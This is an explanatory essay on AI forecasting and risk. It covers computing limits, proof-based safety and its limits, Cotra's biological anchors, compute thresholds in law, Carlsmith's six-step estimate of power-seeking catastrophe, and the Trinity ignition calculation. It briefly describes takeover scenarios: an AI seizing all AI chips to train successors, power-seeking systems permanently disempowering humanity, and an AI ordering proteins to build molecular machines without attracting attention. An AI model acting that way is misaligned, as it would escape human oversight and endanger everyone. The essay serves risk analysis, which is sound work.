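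Cannell said his limits had always applied only to conventional computers, and he agreed that he should state this more often. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023), he argued that Yudkowsky's estimate was wrong if it meant that engineers could build a brain-like computer a million times more efficient without giving up size or speed. If the estimate instead compared the brain with an ideal reversible computer, Cannell accepted the gap but thought it irrelevant to any takeoff in the near future.

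DaemonicSigil's main complaint was that this replaced a thermodynamic limit with an engineering one. The laws of thermodynamics have survived every revolution in physics since the nineteenth century, so a limit derived from them holds for any machine, including one designed by an AI. A limit that depends on superconducting wires being impractical lasts only until somebody makes them practical. Cannell's narrower claim may be a fair forecast of hardware for the next decade or two, but using it to argue about what a superintelligence could invent assumes that the superintelligence will not make the inventions that matter most.

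Estimates of how far computers are from physical limits depend heavily on which limit is used. Cannell put graphics processors one or two orders of magnitude from the limit for conventional machines, while Wolpert put silicon computers seven or eight orders from the Landauer limit. Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain comes anywhere near the Landauer limit. Wolpert noted that ribosomes, which build proteins inside cells, come within about two orders of magnitude of it, and he expected neurons to do much worse. Riedel and Wolpert therefore give some support to Yudkowsky's view that the brain is far from the limit. But Riedel also said that bringing a useful computer close to the limit is an extraordinarily hard engineering problem, so the size of the gap does not indicate how much of it anyone will close, or how fast.

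### Whether efficiency limits a takeoff

Cannell's critics answered that even if he was right about the brain, an AI could still outthink people by using more power. One wrote that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. By Cannell's estimate, a brain-sized model would need about a kilowatt once researchers knew how the brain works, so a one-gigawatt power station could run a million of them. A machine that used 20 kilowatts, a thousand times as much as a brain, would cost about two dollars an hour in electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Byrnes thought the dispute about wires had no direct bearing on AI risk, which is partly why he had been reluctant to join it.

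Cannell had a better argument against an overnight takeoff, based on the supply of chips rather than on thermodynamics. He estimated that in 2023 the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could perform about 10<sup>26</sup> operations a day. He thought that training a human-level AI would take between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that each further level would take ten times more. At the upper figure, an AI that seized all those chips couldn't train its successor within a week. At the lower figure, it might advance three levels in that time. The calculation is useful because a reader can see which number matters most and update it. Unlike the Landauer limit, which hasn't changed since 1961, the estimate has dated quickly, because companies have installed many times more chips since 2023.

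Cannell predicted smooth but transformative progress towards a singularity in about 2048, along the lines of Roodman's model. He also thought AI might cause human extinction by gradually outcompeting people in the economy. His disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how suddenly the danger would arrive, which matters because slower change gives people more chances to notice and correct mistakes.

### Safety by proof

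Some researchers hope to use limits on what machines can do to make AI safe. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also has a physics doctorate, start from the fact that no machine can do the impossible, however intelligent. A superintelligence can't find two even numbers that add up to an odd one. If engineers could prove that a system would never take a certain action, they wouldn't need to worry about how clever it was.

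The plan relies on the fact that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. People would write a requirement, and an AI would produce a program together with a proof that the program meets it. A checker only a few hundred lines long could then verify every step, and secure hardware would run only programs with valid proofs. People would have to trust the checker, the hardware and the requirement, but they wouldn't have to trust the AI or understand how it found the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro called this the only path to controllable general AI.

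Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that people can prove things only about a model of the world. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from a description of a machine and its surroundings, not that the description is accurate. In 2014, for example, researchers found that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip could flip bits in neighbouring rows, because the circuits are packed so closely that they interfere. If somebody had proved a program secure on the assumption that memory changes only when a program writes to it, the proof would still have been valid, but an attacker could have used this effect, called Rowhammer, to break into the computer.

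Proving that a machine meets requirements about people is even harder. A proof could guarantee that a DNA-printing machine checks every order against a list of known pathogens. But to prove that it will never print anything harmful, engineers would need a model of the human body accurate enough to predict the effect of any sequence, and no such model exists.

The method works best for narrow properties of software. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that the core of an operating system, about 9,000 lines of code, did exactly what its specification required. The proof took roughly twenty person-years. AI can take over much of that labour, which makes this part of the plan more realistic, but being better at finding proofs doesn't make the model of the world more accurate. In 2024 Tegmark and Omohundro joined a larger group in writing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which lists a world model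 as a separate part of any guarantee. This only partly answers Dickson's objection, because it lets people examine the assumptions but doesn't ensure that they are right.

### Limits on prediction

Better hardware can't overcome every limit on what a machine can predict. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, calculated how soon a forecast of a bouncing ball fails. When the ball hits a round pin, a small difference in where it strikes becomes a larger difference in where it goes. Heninger estimated that each bounce multiplies the error by about five, so an initial error δ<sub>0</sub> grows after *n* bounces to

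$$\delta_n=\delta_0\times5^{\,n}.$$

If an observer knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, the error grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is about the size of a pin, so the observer can no longer tell which way the ball will go next. An observer who knows the position to a thousandth of a millimetre can predict about six bounces, so measuring ten thousand times more precisely adds only six more.

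This sensitivity to small differences is called chaos. A more intelligent observer can't overcome it, because the measurements don't contain the missing information. But a machine could still be very good at pinball. Skilled players catch the ball on a flipper, which removes the accumulated error, and then aim again. Chaos is therefore reassuring only about plans that need a long forecast and allow no corrections.

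Some predictions fail because the calculation is too large, even though scientists know the equation. Physicists have had the equation for electrons in ordinary matter since 1926. To solve it exactly for one unit of a salt crystal, with 28 electrons, a computer would have to store a number for every possible combination of their positions. With ten points along each of three dimensions, each electron has 1,000 possible positions, so the total is

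$$\left(10^{3}\right)^{28}=10^{84},$$

which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each extra electron multiplies the total by a thousand. A computer with a million times more memory could therefore handle only two more electrons.

Physicists use approximations instead. The running time of one popular method grows as the cube of the number of electrons, so a calculation that takes a minute for 100 electrons takes about 17 hours for 1,000. The running time of a more accurate method grows as the fourth power. If it takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it takes almost two years for 1,000, and its results still differ from some measured properties of simple crystals by several per cent. Quantum computers may eventually do better on some of these problems.

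These computing requirements count against scenarios in which an AI designs new molecular machines by pure calculation and gets them right the first time. Yudkowsky has described one in which an AI orders custom proteins by email and has somebody mix them into a tiny factory. However, an approximate answer may need much less computation than an exact one. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them, without solving the equation. It had learned from more than 100,000 structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory. Nobody has a comparable collection of working molecular machines, so an AI trying to build such a machine would probably have to run experiments, which take time and might attract attention.

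## How much are order-of-magnitude estimates of AI timelines and AI risk worth?

No one can work out from the physical limits on computing alone when an AI will be able to do human work, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Forecasters have often used Fermi estimates for those questions, multiplying several rough guesses. Open Philanthropy used such estimates to guide its grants, and lawmakers now use powers of ten to decide which AI models to regulate.

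### How errors combine

Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, so on a logarithmic scale the errors in a Fermi estimate add up. Take an estimate with six factors, each of which could be ten times too high or ten times too low. If every guess is ten times too high, the product is a million times too high. But if the errors are independent, some guesses will be high and others low, and they will partly cancel. The typical size of a sum of independent errors grows only with the square root of how many there are, so the error in the product, in orders of magnitude, is about

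$$\sqrt{6}\approx 2.45,\qquad\text{and}\qquad 10^{2.45}\approx 280.$$

The product could then be off by a factor of about 280 in either direction. Narrowing each guess to within a factor of three would reduce that to about 15.

The errors in the guesses tend to cancel only if they are independent, which is hard to check when one person has made them all. Somebody who already thinks an event is unlikely may shade every factor down a little, and those errors compound. Cancelling also doesn't help if the formula multiplies the wrong things.

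### How much computing a brain does

Many AI forecasts start from the amount of computing a human brain does. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) expanded on some arguments suggested by Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which measures computing in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer.

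The method he trusted most was to count the brain's signals. A brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. Each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate the effect of one signal. Multiplying the three low figures, then the three high ones, gives a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. That range is cautious because it allows for all three guesses being wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the range would shrink from four orders of magnitude to about two and a half.

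Carlsmith thought 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, and put less than a 10 per cent chance on needing more than 10<sup>21</sup>. He was estimating how much computation would be sufficient, so a better design than the brain's might need less. He asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative, and noted that the experts he found may have leaned towards low figures.

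By this estimate, the hardware to run a brain-sized AI already existed in 2020. A chip costing about $10,000 could perform 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. But nobody had the software, which in machine learning developers get by training a network. Training a network takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that needs about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to label a picture but took 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as much.

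### From the brain to a date

*Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), by Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra, announced her report on when a developer would be able to afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She warned that her figures were "very much in flux". She estimated how much computing the training would take with the methods of 2020 by comparing it with the brain in six ways, which she called biological anchors.

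Alexander works through two of the anchors, both simple products, in *Biological Anchors* (2022). A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the roughly 10<sup>9</sup> seconds it takes a person to grow up performs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. To count the computing done by evolution, Cotra treated every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10<sup>5</sup> FLOP/s. With 10<sup>20</sup> animals alive at any moment over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, the total is 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, which is 17 orders of magnitude more than the first estimate.

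Three more anchors assume a neural network about as large as the brain and use scaling laws to estimate how much data it would need. That amount depends on the horizon, roughly how long it takes to find out whether a change has made the system better. The horizon could be a second for someone playing a slot machine or ten years for someone starting a company. The remaining anchor assumes a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

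Cotra then adjusted the raw figures. She raised the lifetime anchor by several orders of magnitude, partly because human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. The research group Epoch AI, in a 2022 explanation of the report, gives the medians she ended up with:

| Anchor | Median training requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> |
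| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of days to decades | 10<sup>37</sup> |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> |

She assigned 65 per cent of the probability to the three brain-sized networks combined, 10 per cent each to the genome and evolution, and 5 per cent to the lifetime. The remaining 10 per cent covered the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

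To turn this into dates, she estimated the largest training run that anyone could afford in each year. Let *A*(*y*) be the computing available to the biggest spender in year *y*, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since 2020. If *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight on anchor *i*, and *F*<sub>*i*</sub> is its uncertain requirement, then

$$P(\text{affordable by year }y)=\sum_i w_i\,P\big(F_i\le A(y)\big).$$

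If a training run requires 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP, it would have cost $10<sup>16</sup> in 2020, when a dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. That is far more than the world's yearly output. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. If both halve every 2.5 years, the cost falls about 65,000-fold by 2040, to $150 billion. She also expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, reaching $180 billion in 2040. On these assumptions, the run becomes affordable in about 2040.

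Summing over all the anchors gave a probability of about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Such a wide range of requirements can still produce a usable date because effective computing grows exponentially. On the assumptions in the example, it grows about 2.5-fold a year, so each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the date by only about two and a half years, and a thousandfold error moves it by less than eight. The delay per order of magnitude gets longer later, because Cotra capped spending at 1 per cent of the largest economy and expected hardware to stop improving eventually. Alexander changed the weights, spending and growth rates to suit his own views, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

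The same arithmetic made the growth rates far more important than the biology, because an error in a growth rate recurs every year in the same direction.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with past and present forecasters. It begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated from his study of the retina that the brain performs 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. He predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

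Cotra could reply that Moravec had left out training, but Yudkowsky thought the method itself was wrong. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and computers use energy in very different ways. He argued that they also use computation in very different ways, so the brain's total computation is no better a guide. Combining several such estimates doesn't help, because averaging versions of a fundamentally wrong method doesn't correct it.

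Yudkowsky also thought that a calculation based on whichever known method needs the most computing would usually give too late a date, because researchers look for methods that need less and rarely lose what they learn. Cotra had allowed for algorithmic progress by assuming that it halved the computing needed every two or three years. At that rate, researchers should have been able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the computing and only techniques from before 2017, which Yudkowsky didn't believe they could do.

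Alexander collected replies to the dialogue, including one from Paul Christiano that shows why this dispute is hard to settle. Christiano noted that modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used. Modern hardware would have made the win more than 1,000 times cheaper, so hardware seems to have contributed more. But software looks far more important for matching a 2015 program, because the old programs basically can't reach that level with any realistic amount of computing. The 50-fold gain from software therefore applies only to a particular level of performance.

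Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both camps, defended the emphasis on computing power. He argued that the computing power used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. He added that researchers often find better algorithms because they have more computing power for experiments. On his account, a forecast based on hardware also captures some of the progress in software.

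Some people used the evolution anchor as an upper limit, reasoning that if all else failed, a developer with 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP could repeat the search that produced humans. Lin, who reviewed the report in 2022, objected that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible designs that both contains a general AI and is small enough to search efficiently. Without one, enough computing to repeat evolution doesn't guarantee success. The calculation also leaves out the computing needed to simulate a world for the animals to evolve in.

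### Which inputs failed

Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in August 2022. She had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to set off rapid change, without first automating the rest of science. Her colleague Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, had a median of 2043.

Alexander returned to the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), drawing on a 2025 check of Davidson's model by John Crox. Crox replaced its inputs with measurements from Epoch AI. The computing used in the largest training runs had grown 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms had become 3 times more efficient a year, so effective computing had grown

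$$3.6\times3.0\approx10.7\text{-fold a year}.$$

At that rate, an order of magnitude takes just under a year instead of two and a half years. With the new inputs, Davidson's model gave 2030.

The largest error was in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed a gain of about 30 per cent a year, but the measured gain was 200 per cent. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition networks, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 network had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers can improve performance on a simple, well-defined task more directly than they can improve general intelligence. Later research found that the rate varies by an order of magnitude between tasks, and that progress is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found. Cotra had written that she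 spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

Her smaller errors, such as leaving out the growing length of training runs, were all in the same direction, so they didn't cancel out. Four of her six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, but their agreement wasn't independent confirmation and couldn't reveal the problem, because they all relied on similar growth rates.

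Testing the report's sensitivity should have revealed the weak input, but only if someone had tried a wide enough range of values. If efficiency triples every year, the computing needed halves every seven and a half months. The halving times in the sources Cotra considered ranged from 13 to 36 months, and Alexander used about 18 months in his own 2022 experiment. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research came closer to the problem when he argued that the report was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress, rather than distributions that changed over time.

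Alexander concludes that the method mostly worked but one input made the answer wrong. He points out that no shift as radical as Yudkowsky expected has yet occurred, and that the scaling laws have mostly held. But Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error. How much credit Yudkowsky deserves for his reasons depends partly on whether models that reason at length before answering, which appeared in 2024, count as a new approach or an extension of the old one. Alexander thinks these models made too little difference to explain a twenty-year error.

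The evidence from late 2026 makes 2050 look much too late. By November the *AI 2027* team expected AI able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless development was deliberately slowed. Cotra's milestone would come somewhat later, since such an AI would still need time to transform the economy, but her report put the chance of reaching the necessary computing power by 2030 at only about 8 per cent.

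Forecasters have kept her structure and dropped much of the biology. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, still estimates how much effective computing a given ability needs, but now bases that estimate on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Forecasters can check these measurements every few months. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter. Such frequent revisions show that the method responds to evidence and that its dates are still uncertain.

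### Counting powers of ten

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, simplified the calculation in *Situational Awareness* (2024) by comparing AI models with one another rather than with the brain. GPT-2, he wrote, was about as capable as a preschooler, and GPT-4, four years later, as a smart high-school student. Between the two, developers increased effective computing by roughly five orders of magnitude. Computing and algorithms were each contributing about half an order of magnitude a year, so he expected about as large an increase again by the end of 2027. He separately counted the gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a model use tools or reason at length. He concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

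Half an order of magnitude is a factor of 3.2, so Aschenbrenner's rates match the measured 3.6 and 3.0 well. *AI 2027* also agrees with his forecast for 2027. He was close to right on the inputs that threw off Cotra's forecast, though he had four more years of data than she did.

Aschenbrenner's weakest step was converting computing into ability. GPT-4 knew more law than any schoolchild but made arithmetic mistakes that many of them would catch, so a school age describes it poorly. Even if the comparison were exact, two points can't show that each order of magnitude adds the same amount of ability. Christiano's chess example raises another difficulty. A new algorithm counts as an order-of-magnitude gain if it matches an old algorithm's result with a tenth of the computing, but there is no such ratio if the old algorithm could never have reached that result. Aschenbrenner's total therefore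 combines the operations a data centre performs, which engineers can count, with a quantity that depends on which task they choose for the comparison.

### Powers of ten in law

Governments have used the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which models need special rules. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Its developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure in a law it passed later that year. That law requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

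Such a threshold is appealing because developers know before training begins roughly how much computing they will use. Tests for dangerous abilities can't be run until a model exists, and developers may disagree about what the results mean. In 2024, the AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter. A regulator could use computing to choose which models to examine, then base its requirements on what it finds.

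Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing power and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. Better data and training methods can make a small model outperform an older, larger one, and a threshold on training compute doesn't count computing power used after training. Chinchilla had already outperformed the larger Gopher without using more training compute.

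Fixed thresholds also lose their meaning over time, in two ways at once. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. On current trends it projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A rule written for one or two unusual models will soon cover many ordinary ones. Meanwhile, Epoch AI finds that better techniques and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. Suppose that this saving comes entirely from using less computing. An ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in one year would then take

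$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^{2.1}}\approx10^{25}\text{ FLOP}$$

about two years later, and a developer could reach it without crossing California's line. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of ordinary models it covers, but would let more of these cheaper models escape.

Both problems are manageable if officials treat the number as provisional. The European Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model that falls below it. The choice of a round power of ten was partly arbitrary, but that does little harm when crossing the threshold only leads to closer inspection. It would do much more harm if legislators assumed that a model below the threshold was safe.

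### Six steps to five per cent

The best-known attempt to calculate the risk itself is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that make plans, understand what they could do with power, and outperform the best humans at important tasks. He split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

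| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% |
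| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx0.051.$$

Small changes in the inputs change the answer a lot. It would be 12 per cent if each of the first five figures were ten percentage points higher, and less than 2 per cent if each were ten points lower. No measurement is precise enough to rule out either set.

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own figures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the total above 77 per cent, while the philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002 per cent, almost four million times lower. The shared formula showed where the reviewers differed, which their totals alone would not have done, but it didn't lead them to agree.

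In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Treating the first two steps as certain would alone raise his original estimate to 9.9 per cent, the product of the remaining four. Those two steps look much more likely now than they did in 2021, since companies are competing to sell AI that plans and carries out long tasks. Most of the remaining disagreement is about the next three steps, and faster progress in AI provides much less direct evidence about those.

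### Does splitting an event into stages make it look unlikely?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him an even chance at each, which made his overall chance about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky used this as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and hesitating to give any of them a probability near 1.

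Part of the problem is a common cause. Suppose that Trump was either a strong candidate, with a 90 per cent chance at every stage, or a weak one, with a 10 per cent chance, and that both were equally likely. His chance at the first stage is then 50 per cent. But if he survives it, he is probably the strong candidate, so his chance at the second stage rises to 82 per cent, and after that it approaches 90. His chance of surviving all six is

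$$\frac{0.9^6+0.1^6}{2}\approx27\%,$$

compared with 1.6 per cent if somebody multiplies six even chances. Silver's mistake, on this account, was to keep using 50 per cent after imagining that Trump had already done well. The event could still have been a 2 per cent chance that came off, so one nomination doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but the arithmetic shows how large the error can be.

Critics of Carlsmith suspect something similar. If powerful AI systems had already done enormous damage by seeking power, people would have failed to understand or control them, and that should make a complete takeover considerably more likely. Critics also object to how he set up the problem. Soares argued in 2022 that a good outcome needs many things to go right, while disaster can come about in many ways. If safety needed six things to go right, and someone gave each an 80 per cent chance given the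 ones before, they would have to put the chance of safety at only 26 per cent.

Carlsmith's defence is that multiplying is exact when each probability takes the earlier steps into account, which his were meant to do. He also used 95 per cent for the last step, so he was willing to go near 1. Some of his steps are also unlike Silver's. Whether people can afford to build a system has little to do with how hard it is to control, so passing the first step needn't raise the probability of the third. The charge is a reason to check the figures, but it doesn't by itself show that they are too low. One useful check is to merge some steps and see whether the answer changes. Carlsmith's figures imply 10 per cent for the third, fourth and fifth steps together, and somebody who accepts those figures should be comfortable with that number on its own. If it seems too low, the separate guesses need another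 look.

### Replacing guesses with distributions

Researchers working in the same tradition had already found a remedy for one fault of Fermi estimates. In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down an equation for the number of civilisations in our galaxy whose signals we could detect:

$$N=R_*\,f_p\,n_e\,f_l\,f_i\,f_c\,L.$$

*R*<sub>*</sub> is the number of stars that form each year, *f*<sub>*p*</sub> the fraction with planets, and *n*<sub>*e*</sub> the number of habitable planets for each of those stars. The next three factors are the fractions of such planets on which life begins, becomes intelligent and sends signals, and *L* is how many years the signals last. People who put in their best guesses often got a large number and then wondered why no signals had been detected.

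Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, then at Oxford, argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the surprise at finding no other civilisations came from using single guesses for uncertain probabilities. They illustrated this with a simplified galaxy of 100 billion stars. A civilisation appears at a star only if nine independent events happen, and the probability of each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the average of 0.1 for all nine, the chance per star is one in a billion, so we expect 100 civilisations, and an empty galaxy is practically impossible. But if a computer draws the nine probabilities at random many times, about 21 per cent of the galaxies are empty. The average is still 100, but a few very crowded galaxies account for much of it, and half of the galaxies have fewer than about nine civilisations.

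The real uncertainty is much wider. Nobody knows how often life begins on a suitable planet, even to within many orders of magnitude. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used ranges that reflected the scientific literature and the absence of any detected alien civilisations, and put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53 and 99.6 per cent.

In 2022 a health economist who writes as Froolow applied the method to Carlsmith's six steps in *"Dissolving" AI Risk*. Froolow collected estimates for each step from people who follow the debate, then repeatedly drew one at random for each step and multiplied the draws. Most of the products were small, but a minority were very large. Froolow's headline figure for the risk, if advanced AI arrives by 2070, was about 1.6 per cent, well below what many of the same people would have given by multiplying their average guesses.

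Critics replied that Carlsmith's formula gives a probability, whereas Drake's equation gives a number of civilisations. Sandberg and his colleagues wanted to know how often that number is zero. Suppose we think the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent. The overall chance is then the ordinary average, about 10 per cent, which is the figure anyone buying insurance against the catastrophe would need. Froolow had used a geometric average, which gives far more weight to very small values and here comes to about 1.4 per cent.

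The mathematics supports the critics on this point. When factors are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, so replacing Carlsmith's six guesses with independent distributions that have the same averages does not change his 5 per cent estimate. If the factors tend to be high together, the average of their product is higher. Sampling each factor separately hides this, because it combines one person's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about takeover, even though people who are pessimistic about one are often pessimistic about the other.

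The case for the geometric average is stronger if the spread comes from disagreement between people. Geometric averages of the odds have often done better than ordinary averages at combining several people's forecasts of the same event. Froolow's data partly reflect such disagreement, since they come from many respondents. But the respondents were also unsure of their own answers, and the ordinary average is correct for that sort of uncertainty.

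The distribution does contain information that Carlsmith's single product leaves out. A forecaster who reports only the average would say about 10 per cent whether everyone was confident of that figure or the risk was equally likely to be 0.1 or 20 per cent. Research that could determine which figure was right would be very valuable only in the second case, where the answer would change what a government should do.

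## Can the chance of losing control be calculated, as the chance of igniting the atmosphere was?

Carlsmith estimated AI risk by multiplying six personal judgements. Max Tegmark wants AI companies to use a stricter method. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that in May 2025 he urged them not to release a superintelligent system until they had calculated the probability that it would escape human control. His model was a calculation that physicists made before Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, to find out whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," Tegmark said of the AI companies. Whether they could follow the physicists' example depends on what the physicists calculated, which popular accounts often get wrong.

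### Burning nitrogen

Edward Teller asked in 1942, at a small meeting of theorists in Berkeley, whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to fuse. A bomb might heat the surrounding air enough to start this, and the energy released might heat the next layer of air, and so on around the world. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what followed in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile worked through the problem and found such a fire "incredibly unlikely", and Teller soon agreed. At Los Alamos, Emil Konopinski made a more careful calculation, which he, Marvin and Teller set out in a 1946 report, LA-602.

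The report compares the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose. The gain per second, for each nitrogen nucleus, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,N\,\overline{\sigma v}\,Q,$$

where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre, σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, *v* is the speed at which they approach, and *Q* is the energy of one fusion. The bar denotes an average over all collisions, and the half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei. The main loss comes from electrons. Hot nuclei pass energy to them, and they radiate it away as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes without heating the next layer. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss.

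Konopinski, Marvin and Teller didn't know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse. They deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever a figure was in doubt, so they assumed that the nuclei fused every time they touched. This gave a fusion cross-section of 2 barns (a barn is 10<sup>−24</sup> square centimetres), while later measurements put it below 1. They also assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, although some release less, and that all this energy stayed in the air nearby. They considered hydrogen too, because a bomb exploding over the sea might fill the air with steam.

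Even so, the air would lose more energy than fusion supplied at every temperature. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) reports that at 11 billion kelvin, fusion would supply only a thousandth of the energy lost. The margin shrank as the air got hotter and was smallest at about 120 billion kelvin, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. Bombs reach tens of millions of kelvin, less than a thousandth of that temperature.

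No bomb could create the conditions in which the safety margin would be as low as 1.6. The helium nuclei produced by fusion would travel about 57 metres through air that hot before giving up their energy, so a bomb would have to heat a ball of air at least that large in radius. This would take the energy of more than a thousand tonnes of plutonium, whereas the Trinity bomb held about 6 kilograms, and by the report's estimate at least 99 per cent of a bomb's energy would go elsewhere. In a fireball of that size, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would widen the margin further.

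LA-602 gives a bound rather than a numerical probability that the atmosphere will burn. It shows that the fire would go out even on assumptions worse than reality. This was possible because the gain and the loss were both energies, which physicists know how to add up and compare. The bound holds only if the paper considers every way the energy could spread. LA-602 acknowledges this, saying that some more complicated kind of burning remains a distant possibility and that further work is highly desirable because the argument is complex and good experimental data are lacking.

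### Three in a million

The famous probability comes from Compton through the novelist Pearl Buck, who described a conversation with him in *The American Weekly* in 1959. In the passage that Yiu quotes, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Three in a million was therefore the most risk he would accept, and the calculated risk was some smaller, unstated number. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at that limit equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

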